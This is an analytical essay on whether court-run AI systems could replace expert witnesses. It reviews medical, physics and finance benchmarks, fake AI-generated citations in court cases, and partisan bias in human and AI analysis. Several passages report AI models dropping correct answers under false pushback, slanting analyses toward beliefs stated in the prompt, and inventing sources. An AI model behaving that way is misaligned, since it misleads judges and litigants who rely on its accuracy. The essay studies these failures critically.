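Lee's model requires an AI system that answers specialist questions correctly about as often as the experts it would replace. As of late 2026, the best systems do at least that well on some very hard questions in medicine and physics. But researchers test AI mostly on questions with known answers, rather than the disputed questions that litigants mostly hire experts to address.

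### Results in medicine and physics

The most impressive medical result comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described an early version and the test they built for it.

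One study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. An AI model called the "gatekeeper" holds the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. Another AI model compares the diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Doctors who re-marked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with this automated marker, and where they disagreed, it had usually been too strict.

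*Science* published the full results on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 83% of the hard cases right. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

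The physicians worked alone, and Microsoft did not test its system against teams of specialists. A generalist who suspects a rare infection would normally refer the patient to a specialist in such infections, and a solicitor would hire the same kind of specialist as an expert witness. So a medical expert witness would probably be right more than 36% of the time. The cases were also simulations. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but hasn't given a start date.

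For Lee's purposes, the way MAI-DxO reached its answers matters almost as much as its score, because it had to work out which facts to ask for. A weakness of deciding the facts first was that the family with the cracked walls might not know the species of tree mattered. An AI system that asks good questions could tell their solicitor to find out the species, and the family might then not need an engineer before the first hearing.

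*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the answers are easy to check but can't be guessed. With web access and the ability to write and run programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under US$3. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46. Eight hours of an expert witness's time costs about £1,900 at the average rate in Bond Solon's survey.

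Each system took the test only once. With a sample this small, a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from almost nothing to about 11%. The choice of system also matters a great deal. On the same problems, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34 right, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, got 27 and 21. A court worried about confidential documents might prefer an open-weight model, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, but these two got about half the problems wrong in this test.

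The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right each time. Similarly, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-marked leading physics tests found faults in the tests themselves. Some of the low scores that sceptics cite may therefore partly reflect bad answer keys.

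Chandra and colleagues marked only the final answers, whereas *Dasreef* requires an expert to show the reasoning too. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems must derive and extend physics results, is based on the premise that a matching number doesn't prove an argument valid. The systems' remaining failures included missing reasoning steps and algebra errors.

### Tests closer to court work

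Judges face financial questions, such as why a share price fell, more often than questions like the physics problem about how quickly axions turn into light. AI has done much worse on tests of financial questions, though most of those tests used models that are no longer the best.

An economist preparing an event study has to decide which of the day's news could have moved the price. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) tested 14 AI agents on this kind of decision. In 82 cases, the agents read invented news about a company mixed with real articles, and gave each item three labels. The best agent matched the experts on all three labels 52.4% of the time, and no agent reached 75% even when each label was counted separately. The experts' labels were the answer key, so some of the shortfall could be due to the experts' own errors.

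The false alarms are more worrying. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well on the invented news, but GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 7% of the surrounding articles and Opus wrongly flagged 35%. Suppose five irrelevant stories about a company came out on the day its shares fell. If the errors are independent, a system with a 7% false-alarm rate has a 30% chance of flagging at least one of them (1 − 0.93⁵). At 35%, the chance is 88%, so a court using the second system would usually find a false rival explanation for the price drop, which would help the company. Both developers have since released stronger models, but the comparison shows that two systems with similar headline scores can have very different false-alarm rates.

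Valuation has a similar gap. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared investment reports by four leading AI agents with reports by professional analysts at two firms. The AI reports were well organised and full of numbers, but they were worse at justifying their assumptions and at showing how different assumptions would change the result. Their forecasts of revenue and earnings were also less accurate. That was in April, and the systems have improved since. Still, if Lee is right that most expert disputes come back to the assumptions, failing to justify them well is an important weakness.

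AI may be more useful in finance for running the same study many times. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to re-run 324 finance papers under every combination of defensible choices. It cites evidence from Gao and Xiao that AI agents given the same data choose different methods, so a court that ran an event study once would get one of several possible answers, much as if it had picked an economist at random. The court could instead run 24 versions of the study, using four estimation windows, three market indices and two ways of handling unusual days. If 22 of them showed a significant fall, the judge would learn much more than from two contradictory reports. Someone would still have to decide which choices are defensible, and the parties would fight about that, but the argument would be narrower than the one they have now and could take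 place before anyone sees the results.

Medical tests of AI have moved closer to real evidence. In a study that *Science* published in April 2026, researchers tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, on the written records of real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model reached a correct or very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. This part of the study covered 76 cases, so the gap was about nine patients. The model and the physicians both worked only from documents, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*.

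In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), David Reich, the chief clinical officer of a New York hospital system, called the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". He added that reaching a tricky final diagnosis doesn't necessarily reflect how medicine works in practice. M3 Global Research reports that a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too soon when several remain possible. An expert witness who did this would be dangerous, because the cases people litigate are the ones with several possible causes.

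Forensic experts often compare two samples, for example to decide whether the same person wrote two messages. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) warns against assuming that AI's test results carry over to real cases. Researchers have mostly tested AI on English academic prose, short essays and fiction, but the police are more likely to have a dozen text messages that switch between two languages.

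None of these studies tested AI on why a wall had cracked. The closest problem may be the only one that Astra failed with web access, which no other system solved either. It was an inverse problem, in which the solver has to work back from a result to its cause. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers often have to work out the physics behind slightly imprecise data. An engineer looking at a crack does much the same. But the result is weak evidence at most, because it comes from one problem out of 50 and the wording was tricky.

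### How a test differs from a lawsuit

The doctors' puzzles were hard, but each had a known answer. Much litigation concerns questions that nobody will ever settle, such as whether a patient would have recovered if the surgeon had operated on Tuesday, so there is no correct answer to check a system's response against. One could use the majority opinion of specialists instead, but that would reward a system for leaving out the minority view.

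Parties tend to settle when the answer is clear, so the questions left for a judge are harder than average. Suppose an AI system gets 98% of easy questions right and 70% of hard ones. On a test with nine easy questions for every hard one, it scores 95%. If four out of five questions that reach a judge are hard, its accuracy in court falls to about 76%. These figures are invented, but any test that samples from a profession's ordinary work will overstate accuracy in court for the same reason.

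The facts in the tests are also unrealistically complete and reliable. Microsoft's gatekeeper never lied or lost a document. If someone ordered a test that the original doctors hadn't run, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result that fit the rest of the case. This was sensible for an experiment, because refusing would have revealed which tests didn't matter. But in the cracked-walls case, a soil test that nobody paid for doesn't exist, and the builder's account of how deep the footings go may be false. A useful AI system would have to say that it couldn't answer without the soil test. The published scores reward right answers, so they are weak evidence of whether a system will refuse when it should.

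Nobody in these tests was trying to produce a wrong answer, either. Lawyers choose which documents go in and how to word the question, and either choice can tilt the result even when the system has no stake in the case. They also dispute the output, and there is some experimental support for Andrew Bell's reservation that AI systems calmly withdraw their answers when challenged. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks and describes how AI agents damage correct work when a user falsely claims they made a mistake. Under Lee's model, the parties are supposed to point out errors in the synthesis. If the builder's barrister insists that a correct passage about clay is wrong, the system might change it. A person would have to decide which objections were good before any of them reached the AI system.

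Deciding what to ask is also some of the hardest work. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project, after settling on a question. In their experience, current agents aren't good at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding a better one. Lee would have a judge frame the question. Judges understand the legal issue better than any engineer does, but they may still ask the wrong technical question, such as one about the footings when the real problem is a leaking pipe.

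### Invented and misread sources

The best-known failure involved an expert on AI. In *Kohls v Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against political deepfakes (realistic fake videos or audio), Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor hired by the state, submitted a declaration. PPC Land's *Minnesota court rejects expert testimony tainted by AI-generated citations* reports that he had used GPT-4o to help draft it. The challengers couldn't find a 2023 study he had cited on deepfake videos and political attitudes, because it didn't exist. Hancock admitted that the declaration cited two nonexistent articles.

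In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded a Stanford AI expert's declaration. She wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court", according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025). The state's lawyers said they hadn't known about the fake citations, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"* (2025) quotes the judge accepting that.

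Later that year, the same thing happened on a smaller scale to Anthropic, an AI company. When music publishers sued the company, one of its witnesses filed a declaration whose citations an AI tool had formatted. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) explains that the tool got some citations right and falsified one, though its link led to a real article. Anthropic said that a manual check had missed the mistake. The court was unimpressed but did not exclude the whole declaration.

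The example with the most serious consequences is from August 2026, when a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, excluded an expert in *LeDoux v Outliers* whose report cited academic articles that didn't exist. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer admitted helping to prepare the expert reports with two AI tools she said she didn't understand how to use. The experts apparently hadn't checked the citations. Without this expert, the plaintiff didn't have enough evidence to go to trial, and the court dismissed the claims for good.

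These cases don't show how often AI invents sources, because they include only the fakes that opponents or judges caught. Nobody counts the reports with sound citations or the fakes that went unnoticed. The cases do weaken one argument for keeping human experts, that a professional who signs a report will stand behind it. In *Kohls* and *LeDoux*, a qualified person signed a report containing fake references that a few minutes' searching would have exposed.

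Lee's requirement that an AI synthesis link to its sources is a good defence against invented articles, because a junior solicitor can click on the links. It helps much less when the system misapplies a real article. *TheoPhysEval* gives clear examples from systems that could search the web. Gemini and GLM both took formulas that hold in five dimensions from a relevant paper and used them on a four-dimensional problem. Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant paper although the problem specified different data. It didn't make that mistake without web access.

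Anyone checking those citations would have found a real paper containing the formula or data the system had used, but only someone who understood the physics would have noticed that it didn't fit the problem. The equivalent mistake in the cracked-walls case would be relying on a sound study of the wrong kind of clay.

Giving AI web access doesn't reliably fix this. With it, Astra's score rose from 46 to 49, Opus stayed at 46 and GLM fell from 26 to 21. GLM's fall came largely from one early sign error in a set of linked problems, which made the rest wrong too. Chandra and colleagues say the differences are generally within the range of chance.

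A second AI system could check the first. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested this on financial spreadsheets, using an AI marker to decide whether they met particular criteria. The marker agreed with human experts on 96.4% of 1,152 decisions, but most of the criteria probably weren't in doubt. Judging by the published error rates, it missed about one in nine of the faults the experts had found. It would still save a lot of time as a first check, before a person looks at the doubtful passages.

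### How often human experts are wrong

A fair assessment of these results compares AI with people on the same questions. The best available comparison is the physicians' figures, which are poor.

| Test | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases from a medical journal (EconoTimes) | 83% right | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| Typical emergency cases (EconoTimes) | 80% right | 47% |
| Real emergency records, older AI model (Human Progress) | about 67% right or very close | roughly 50% to 55% |
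| Unpublished physics problems (Chandra and colleagues) | 98% right | Experts who set the problems made errors in several solutions |

The last row shows that specialists with plenty of time make mistakes in their own subject, and that they may find them only when somebody else gets a different answer. It doesn't give a human error rate, because the physicists weren't sitting a test. Their mistakes are an argument for AI and also for having more than one opinion. If a court had asked only one of those physicists, or only Astra, nobody would have known there was anything to recheck.

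Disagreement between experts in court gives another rough measure of how often they are wrong. When two experts contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree in a proportion *d* of cases, their average error rate is at least *d*/2, and higher if they sometimes agree on the wrong answer. Opposing experts who always contradict each other are right exactly half the time on average. In Rares's valuation case, at least one pair of valuers was off by many millions of dollars.

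The figure doesn't show that the experts are incompetent. Solicitors chose them because they disagreed, so it reflects hiring as much as skill. Judges also don't choose between experts at random, and cross-examination may reveal which one is right. A court should compare how often the judge gets the answer right after hearing two experts with how often the judge does so after reading an AI synthesis. An AI system that is right 80% of the time would be a big improvement if judges who hear from experts are right 65% of the time, but it would be worse if they are right 90% of the time. The studies of doctors and physicists don't show which of those figures is closer.

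An AI system's mistakes can also spread further than an expert's. An engineer who misunderstands clay gets a handful of cases wrong, and the engineer on the other side may point out the mistake. If every court in the country uses one system and it is wrong about clay, every family on that soil gets the same wrong answer. But correcting the system once fixes the error in every court, whereas engineers have to be corrected individually.

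### What test would justify using AI in court

A convincing test would use questions like the ones courts ask, but whose answers can be checked. Some houses are demolished after engineers report on them, and anyone can then measure the footings. Some companies are sold soon after an expert values them. For event studies, researchers could take real share prices, add a fall of known size to one day's price, and see who estimates the fall most accurately.

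The AI system and independent human experts would then get the same file, with its gaps and contradictions left in and each side's factual assumptions attached. Lawyers would object to the draft reports, deliberately including some bad objections. Markers who didn't know which reports came from people would count the errors that could change who wins or by how much. They would also check whether about 80% of the opinions the AI gives with 80% confidence are right, and whether it declines to answer when the file lacks a necessary fact.

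The test would have to be much larger than the ones so far, including those with 50 physics problems and 82 financial cases. Suppose human experts make a serious error on 10% of questions and the AI system on 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each would have to answer about 430 questions, although fewer might be enough if both answered the same ones. A system that can value a listed company may know very little about clay, so a pass would count only for the field tested.

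How accurate an AI system needs to be depends on what the litigants would have without it. In a $25 million shareholder claim, they would have two well-paid economists and a judge with weeks to question them, so the system should lead to decisions at least as good. For a family who can't afford an engineer, a system that makes more mistakes than a good engineer could still be worth using, provided the judge knows roughly how many it makes.

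Most of the cost would be the experts' time. If each question took an expert a day, 430 questions would cost about £820,000 at Bond Solon's average rate. Based on its average cost on the physics problems, Astra would answer the same number for less than US$1,300. Courts could keep the experts' answers and test each new model against them for little more than that, as long as they kept the questions secret from the companies that train the models.

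## Whether AI would remove partisan bias

An AI system earns no fee from the side that uses it and has no future work from the same solicitors at stake, so replacing experts with AI would remove the partisan bias that comes from money and loyalty. But the way a party chooses its expert or words its question can also slant an opinion, and a party can choose between AI systems and reword its questions for far less money.

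### How hiring changes an expert's opinion

The best evidence that hiring alone can bias an expert comes from *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and misled them about which side they were working for.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers ran the experiment. They offered experts free training in two tests of how dangerous an offender is. In return, the experts had to come back a few weeks later and score files for what they thought was another state's justice system, which paid US$100 a file. A retired lawyer then met them for 15 minutes and told half that he was with the prosecution and half that he was with the defence. Everyone scored the same three files from real past cases, and some scored a fourth. Only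 four of the 108 experts guessed the truth.

On one test, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which has a maximum score of 40, the prosecution's experts scored the offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time. The researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, and in 29% of the pairs the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. The effect was weaker on the other test, the Static-99, which Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgment.

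Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, reports a largest effect of *d* = 0.85, meaning the two groups' average scores were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen expert from the other group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

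The experts apparently didn't notice any of this. When the researchers later asked them who was most vulnerable to such bias, those in the public sector named private practitioners, and the older and younger experts named each other. This is a problem for codes of conduct, because an expert who sincerely feels impartial will sign one and continue as before.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high or the defence's too low. It also tested only one profession on one kind of file. A short talk and a few hundred dollars are a weaker inducement than months of work for a client, so the effect in real cases could be larger. But nobody was going to cross-examine these experts, and the prospect of cross-examination might have made them more careful.

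Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Each was told that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, although the defence's experts put more weight on evidence against the allegation than the alleged victim's experts did. Two earlier sets of experiments used the same materials, and only one produced the bias. Otzipka and Volbert also had half the participants test three competing explanations against each piece of evidence, but this made no significant difference.

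So hiring can bias experts without their knowing it, but the size of the effect seems to vary a lot with the task.

### Choosing an expert who already agrees

Murrie had to use deception because, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, lawyers in real cases look for experts they have reason to think will support them. Hiring such an expert affects which opinion the judge hears without changing the expert's opinion.

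Experts also choose their clients. Neal surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group was more strongly opposed to the death penalty. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. This self-selection is limited, but it can still matter because a lawyer needs to find only one expert.

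Selection can easily matter more than the effect Murrie found. Suppose honest economists' estimates of a shareholder loss are normally distributed with a mean of $25 million and a standard deviation of $5 million. Each side consults a few economists at random and hires the one whose estimate helps it most.

| Economists each side consults | Company's expert, on average | Shareholders' expert, on average | Gap in standard deviations |
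|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.0 million | $25.0 million | 0 |
| 2 | $22.2 million | $27.8 million | 1.1 |
| 5 | $19.2 million | $30.8 million | 2.3 |
| 68 | $13.2 million | $36.8 million | 4.7 |

If each side consults only two economists, the gap is wider than the largest in Murrie's experiment. Sixty-eight is the number of experts consulted in Jessel's story. Every economist in the table is honest and would give either side the same answer, so a duty of impartiality does not narrow the gap.

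### How much honest analysts disagree

Selection works only if honest experts disagree, and in finance they disagree a lot. In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues had 164 teams of finance researchers test the same six hypotheses on the same 720 million trade records from a European share index future. No team had a client, and every team that finished became a co-author whatever it found.

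One hypothesis was that market efficiency, roughly how unpredictable prices are, had not changed over time. The median team found that it had fallen by 1.1% a year. The middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points, about twice the range expected from the statistical uncertainty in a typical team's estimate. One team reported a rise of 74,491%. The teams disagreed less on questions that involved fewer choices, such as how clients' share of trading had changed.

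Teams with better credentials did not agree more closely. Feedback reduced the spread, which had fallen by 47% once the teams had read reviewers' comments, seen the five best papers and revised their results. Most teams had underestimated how far apart they would be. So a judge who receives two contradictory event studies can't conclude that either economist is biased, and the economists themselves may be surprised that they disagree.

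In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the exercise by giving ten years of trades in an American share fund to 150 AI agents running on two of Anthropic's Claude models. The AI version cost US$1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human version had used roughly 27 years of researchers' time. The agents used a narrower range of methods than people had, but they still disagreed. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it had risen by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found it had fallen by almost 5%.

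Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, many copied them. On trading volume, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement reached by copying gives a court very little evidence about which answer is right.

### How a party could slant an AI system's answer

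A party that replaces its expert with an AI system therefore still has a range of defensible opinions to choose from. The party can seek the one it wants by adjusting the wording of the question, choosing which sources and assumptions to supply, or asking repeatedly and filing only the most favourable answer.

A solicitor's question often shows what the client believes, and that alone may slant an AI's answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The agents differed only in a short paragraph telling each one what it believed. All were told to be rigorous, and none was told to reach a particular result. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration raised support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find that it lowered support.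 The gap was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real effect.

Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds before choosing one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical after the first round, but they diverged as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents picked their final analyses. One agent took an unwelcome result as a sign that it needed to adjust for differences between countries, while an agent with the opposite belief accepted a similar result as evidence.

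Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect. Over nearly 5,000 runs, calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible in the prompt made only a modest difference. Telling the system to hunt for support had a much larger effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that most openly encouraged hunting. Miao's agents had to search through many more analyses, which may be why a stated belief was enough to change their results. If so, a court should worry more about a system that keeps searching than about one that answers a question once.

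Telling an AI system to be fair doesn't reliably remove partisan bias. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two AI models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions for a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. The summaries tended to favour the reader's role even when the prompt asked for balance. The effect was small in their first test, where summaries for partisan lawyers scored about half a point worse than those for judges on a ten-point scale of bias. The prompts for lawyers had also asked for arguments that supported the client, so part of the slant came from following instructions. Cho and colleagues are more concerned that future systems will infer the user's role from earlier conversations and slant their summaries without being asked.

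Pressure from the user after a model's first answer can also change that answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), it did so significantly for five of the six models tested. The overall shift was probably between 8 and 17 percentage points. A neutral request to reconsider had a different effect, so the shift was a response to the pressure and not just to being asked again.

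Irrelevant details can also affect a model's answers. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) gave models short legal scenarios and varied the prestige of the people or companies in them. In a corporate case, four models gave dollar figures between 1.6 and 2.1 times as high when the company was prestigious. But an expert witness's university influenced three of those models less than it influences people. So AI has some human biases and not others, and a solicitor could learn by trial and error which details are worth including.

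Slant from the choice of sources and assumptions is harder to see, because every statement in the answer may be true. In Miao's experiment, the most important choice was whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving. Both measures are reasonable, but counting residents strongly favoured the conclusion that immigration lowers support for welfare, while counting arrivals favoured the opposite. Each group of agents leaned towards the measure that suited its beliefs. The builder in the cracked-walls case could similarly give the system five sound studies of thirsty trees and none of shallow footings, and anyone who checked the links would find the summary accurate.

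The last method is to ask many times. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that AI models produce different analyses from the same prompt even with identical settings. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) adds that a user could keep changing the prompt until the output supports the conclusion they want. In Miao's study, a run took about 15 minutes and cost US$1.68. If an honest run has only a 5% chance of giving the answer a party wants, the chance of getting it at least once in 68 runs is 97% (1 − 0.95⁶⁸). Those runs would cost about US$114 in total, which must be far less than Jessel's solicitor spent.

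The other side would struggle to prove this from the report it received. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports from Miao's agents, and most human reviewers passed 78% of a sample. Bertran and colleagues had more success detecting cruder attempts. Their AI auditor, which could see everything the agent had done, rejected 57% of the runs from the prompt that most encouraged hunting, compared with 23% from the neutral prompt. A party could still file a report from the 43% that passed.

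### Whether a court-run system would be neutral

Lee would have the court operate the system, which would remove much of this bias. Neither side would hire it, so there would be no client to please, and neither side could run it 68 times and hide 67 of the answers. Lee says a court-run AI chronology would give judges "a neutral map of the documentary terrain", and he presumably hopes for something similar from an AI synthesis of specialised knowledge.

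Someone still has to choose a method, however, even if the parties don't. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 50 agents running on one Claude model measured market efficiency in one standard way, while 87% of the 100 running on the other used a different one. The two methods can give opposite answers. If a court bought only one of those models, its purchasing department would in effect choose the method for every case on the subject, probably without knowing there was a choice.

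A single model also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 100 similar cases depend on the same technical point, and the chance of getting it wrong is 10%. If 100 experts decide independently, about ten cases will go wrong. If one model decides them all the same way, there is a 90% chance that none goes wrong and a 10% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is the same, but if the model is wrong, every error favours the same kind of litigant, such as builders over homeowners. To the homeowners, that would look very like partisan bias.

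The parties would keep some influence too. Lee wants courts to buy access to existing commercial models, so a litigant could probably buy access to the same one. Before agreeing to the wording of a question, an insurer could test 50 versions in private and propose the one whose answer favours it most. The family could afford to do the same but might not think of it. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims would soon know better than the judge how the model tends to answer.

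The company that makes the model may also have its own interests. A court could hardly use Anthropic's model to decide a technical question in the music publishers' case against Anthropic, so it would need a second supplier for some cases.

### What courts could do about it

The simplest remedy is for the parties to agree on the questions. If they can't, the court can run both versions. Getting the same answer from both settles the dispute over wording, and if the answers differ, the judge knows before relying on the system that its answer depends on how the question is asked. To deal with parties rehearsing their questions on a model, the court could fix the questions first and choose the model afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter version for researchers, who would commit to an analysis and then run it on the next model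 to come out, so that they couldn't tune it to that model in advance.

Using several models would show which methods each tends to use. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends many runs and models from at least two providers. When Gao and Xiao repeated part of their experiment with 35 agents running on OpenAI's models, 34 measured trading volume by counting shares, compared with only 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A court that used both companies' models would be more likely to notice that the choice of measure matters. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the models may all miss the same thing. All 150 Claude agents used the same general statistical approach, and none used one that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The researchers think their instructions may explain part of that.

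Logs can reveal hidden runs. Miao and colleagues point out that AI makes it easier to search for a convenient analysis but also easier to audit the search, because a system can record every analysis it tried. No human expert keeps such a record. The log should include the full prompts and outputs, since a checklist would leave things out. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work didn't fit the categories they had drawn up in advance, and in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. Logging works best if the court runs the system, because a party that runs its own can experiment on one account and then produce a clean log on another.

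The most useful remedy is probably to report the whole spread of results. Miao and colleagues propose the *m*-value, which measures how unusual a claimed result is among those from analyses that reviewers have accepted as sound. It is twice the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the claim, or twice the share with one at least as low, whichever is smaller. Suppose an economist says that the hidden news cut a share price by 8%, and only 3 of 200 sound analyses found a fall of at least that size. The *m*-value is 2 × 3/200, or 3%. When the researchers applied this measure to the human teams' work on immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an *m*-value below 5%, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had reported typical analyses. Building the comparison cost about US$100.

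A low *m*-value is a reason to question an expert, but it doesn't prove the expert wrong. The engineer who notices a leaking pipe when everyone else is arguing about trees will also look unusual. The number also depends on which analyses the AI agents run. An economist who used the approach that Gao and Xiao's agents never ran might look like an outlier, even though most human teams had preferred it.

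Gao and Xiao built a system that decides which analyses count as sound before running any of them. One AI agent lists the possible analyses, a second rejects the indefensible ones, a third runs the rest and a fourth checks the code. They tried it on ten published studies, at a median cost of US$56 per study. It reproduced the original result every time, but for two of the studies, none of the approved alternatives supported the published conclusion at the usual level of significance.

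If 60% of the analyses favour the shareholders, that doesn't mean there is a 60% chance they are right. The system counts each analysis once, so near-duplicates inflate the percentage, and methods nobody thought of are left out. Deciding cases by majority would also give both sides a reason to pad the list with analyses that favour them. It would be better for judges to look for the choice that most affects the result. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates of trading volume. A judge who knows that can ask which of the two the claim is about, and may not need to hear much about the other choices.

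## Whether an AI's opinion can be tested in court

Even if the court's AI system is accurate and neither side has slanted its answer, a builder who loses because of that answer will want to challenge it, and there will be no witness to question. Courts rely on questioning to find faults in expert opinions, so Lee's model needs another way to find them. It also needs rules that allow this, and most current rules assume that every opinion comes from a person.

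### What cross-examination does

The builder's barrister might start with the qualifications of the family's engineer, who may have spent thirty years on bridges and never dug up a house footing. The barrister would then go through the engineer's reasoning, asking, for example, why the engineer ruled out a leaking pipe. The engineer has to answer without help from the solicitors, and an excuse made up on the spot may not match the site notes.

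The most valuable answers are often concessions. If the engineer agrees that older trees would have changed the conclusion, the judge learns that the case depends on the planting date. The judge can trust that answer more than most, because it hurts the side paying the engineer.

The prospect of cross-examination can also improve an expert's report, even if the case settles before the expert is questioned. An engineer who expects to be asked about a pipe is more likely to check it.

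Cross-examination is far from a perfect test. A barrister who doesn't understand clay won't know what to ask, and a glib engineer may seem more convincing than a careful one. Under rule 35.5 of England's Civil Procedure Rules, experts give their evidence in writing unless the court directs otherwise, and in smaller claims the court won't order an expert to attend unless justice requires it. The parties can send written questions instead. Many English cases must therefore depend on opinions that nobody has cross-examined, but there is still a named engineer whom the court could call if something looked wrong.

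### What could replace it

| What a barrister tests | With an engineer | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Training and past work | Published error rates on similar questions |
| Reasoning | Questions about each step | Source links and a log of what the system did |
| Dependence on assumptions | "What if the trees were older?" | Running the question again with one fact changed |
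| Concessions | Answers that hurt the client | No real equivalent |
| Responsibility | Negligence claims, discipline, loss of reputation | Nobody, unless a person signs |

A court could end up knowing more about an AI system's qualifications than about a human expert's. An engineer's CV lists degrees and projects, but hardly any engineer can show how often their past opinions turned out to be right. Researchers can measure that for an AI system, but the error rate is an average. Suppose a system gets 5% of questions about footings wrong. It might get 2% wrong on common clays and 32% wrong on a rare clay that accounts for a tenth of the questions. The builder's barrister would want the figure for the clay under this house, and the test may have included too few questions about that clay to produce one.

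Source links let the parties check that each statement has some support, but they don't show what the system left out. If the expert were a human engineer, a barrister would find this out by asking what else the engineer had read. A log can provide some of this information if it records the searches, the documents the system opened and discarded, the exact question and the version of the model.

Even a full log may not show why the system gave one answer rather than another. In a speech comparing the Australian rules, Kyrou (2026), the judge who heads the federal Administrative Review Tribunal, cites Robert French, a former Chief Justice of the High Court. French asked whether resolving a dispute with a tool nobody can see inside is any different from "a throw of the dice". The comparison is a little unfair, because a system, unlike dice, can have a track record. If it is right 95% of the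 time in blind tests, a judge has some reason to trust it without knowing how it works. Lee admitted the lip-reader's evidence without a full account of how anyone reads lips. But the losing side is entitled to reasons, and the system's track record doesn't explain its conclusion about the house.

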